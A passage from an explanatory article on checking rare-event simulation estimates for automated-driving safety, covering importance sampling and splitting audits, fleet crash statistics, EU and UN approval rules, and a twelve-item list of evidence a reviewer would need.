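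Software updates are probably the best reason to use simulation. A field test of 9 million kilometres applies only to the software version tested, and manufacturers may release a new one every few weeks. Engineers can rerun a simulation within days. To compare two versions, they can run both on the same random scenarios, so that differences in the results come from the software and not from chance.

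If engineers fix the failures they saw and then rerun the same scenarios, the new version will look safer than it is, so the final estimate needs fresh random numbers. A proposal distribution learned on the old version may also miss a fault that the update introduced. Engineers then have to learn a new one, which offsets some of the reduction in simulation runs measured in the driving experiments.

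### Who checks the proposal distribution?

Mistakes in rare-event methods often make the software look safer than it is, because a proposal distribution or score function can miss a group of failures. A manufacturer who tries several proposals and keeps the one that gives the lowest failure probability may select the worst proposal without intending to deceive anyone.

There seems to be no agreed way to audit either choice. The EU guidance on simulated scenarios calls for realistic weights, sampling distributions and models of weaknesses, but its description of the method doesn't explain how an authority could discover that an altered simulation had missed some failures. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers ADAS that steer and control speed for a driver, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains, but a credible simulator can still be used with a bad proposal distribution.

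A falsification search could be a practical check on the manufacturer's proposal. The reviewer runs a separate search for failures, without giving it access to the proposal, and calculates the likelihood ratio, or weight, of each failure it finds. A single failure with a weight above N × p̂ would have more than doubled the estimate p̂ from an experiment with N runs. In the sensor-noise example, N is 540 and p̂ is one in a million, so the threshold is about 0.0005. A failure on the forgotten negative side has a weight of at least 5 × 10¹⁴, so one is enough to reject the proposal.

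To check importance splitting, the reviewer can replay the same failures and watch the score. Splitting can find a kind of failure if the score rises level by level, but will nearly always miss it if the score stays low until the moment of impact, as with the pedestrian behind the bus. Neither check helps with failures that the separate search also misses.

### What a fleet's record can show

Companies that already run driverless cars can offer records of real driving, which have no model error and are strong evidence about common crashes. Suppose human drivers in a city have two injury crashes per million miles, or 100 in 50 million miles, and a driverless fleet has 50 over the same distance. The exact 95% interval for the fleet's expected count is 37 to 66 crashes, which corresponds to a crash rate 34% to 63% below the human rate.

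The same 50 million miles provide almost no evidence about the death rate. At the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 0.55 fatal injuries over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a 58% chance of having none. The EU's limit on small series makes the wait longer, since 1,500 vehicles each operating ten hours a day would take about five and a half years to reach the 30 million hours that would support a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

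Fleet records have other weaknesses as evidence for approval. They don't exist before the first release, mix many software versions, and apply only to the places and conditions in which the fleet drove. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that human crash data is hard to break down to matching conditions. Scanlon writes in a conference paper on crash data that, for some technologies, only the developer holds the necessary information, so outside researchers depend on the company to publish it. Scanlon's conditions for scientific consensus include available data, credible research, and an accumulation of peer-reviewed or independent reports.

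Simulation and fleet records work better together than either does alone. Before release, a manufacturer can use the simulator to predict the rate of events common enough to count, such as hard braking or minor collisions. If it predicts one minor collision per million kilometres and the fleet has four or more in its first million kilometres, the prediction is probably wrong, because that would happen only 1.9% of the time if it were right. The authority then has reason to distrust the same simulator's figure for deaths, years before fleet records could directly show that figure to be wrong. The UN rules already require monitoring after release, and ISO 21448 asks manufacturers to keep checking the accuracy of their residual-risk estimate.

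### What a reviewer would need to see

Under the 2022 EU rules, manufacturers may keep their detailed safety analysis confidential, but they must let the approval authority inspect it and must keep it for ten years after production ends. An authority could therefore ask to see everything behind a rare-event estimate in order to check it.

1. The failure written as a formula, with its time limit, and the exact versions of the driving software and the simulator.
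2. The probability distribution of every random input, the data behind it, and any dependence between inputs, such as how long a lost pedestrian stays lost. The manufacturer should repeat the estimate with a second plausible distribution.
3. The conversion to deaths or collisions per hour, including how often each scenario occurs, how severe the collisions are, and an upper limit for situations that nobody modelled.
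4. Evidence that the simulator matches reality in these scenarios, and a list of the conditions it can't represent.
5. A log of every run, including learning runs, abandoned experiments and earlier attempts, with a stopping rule that the manufacturer wrote down before the first run. Without the log, a reviewer can't tell a first attempt from a fourteenth.
6. For importance sampling, the formula of the proposal distribution, the share of runs from the original distribution, the effective sample size, and the largest single weight. The reviewer also needs the weights of failures from a separate search.
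7. For importance splitting, the score function, the levels, and the number of runs that passed each one. The reviewer should also ask how many of the original runs the final failures descend from, because a hundred failures with two ancestors are weak evidence. A second estimate with a quite different score is worth the cost.
8. Several independent repetitions, so that the reviewer can compare their spread with the stated error. This exposes uneven weights but not a missed group of failures.
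9. A comparison with plain Monte Carlo on a milder failure. If the gap falls below five metres once in 1,000 runs, 100,000 plain runs measure that probability with a relative error of 10%, and the rare-event method should give the same answer.
10. A batch of plain runs on the real failure. If the manufacturer claims one in a million, 300,000 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the true figure in the simulator is below one in 100,000. At Warner and colleagues' speed and price, this costs about $4,700.
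11. Replays of failing runs, picked at random in proportion to their weights. The reviewer can then judge whether the failures that dominate the estimate could happen on a real road.
12. Predicted rates for common events, for comparison with the fleet after release.

Much of this list also applies to plain Monte Carlo, but items 6 to 10 are needed only for rare-event methods. Item 10 is the simplest protection against a badly wrong estimate because it doesn't depend on the proposal or the score. It can't confirm the claimed probability of one in a million, but it would expose most estimates that are too low by a factor of ten or more.
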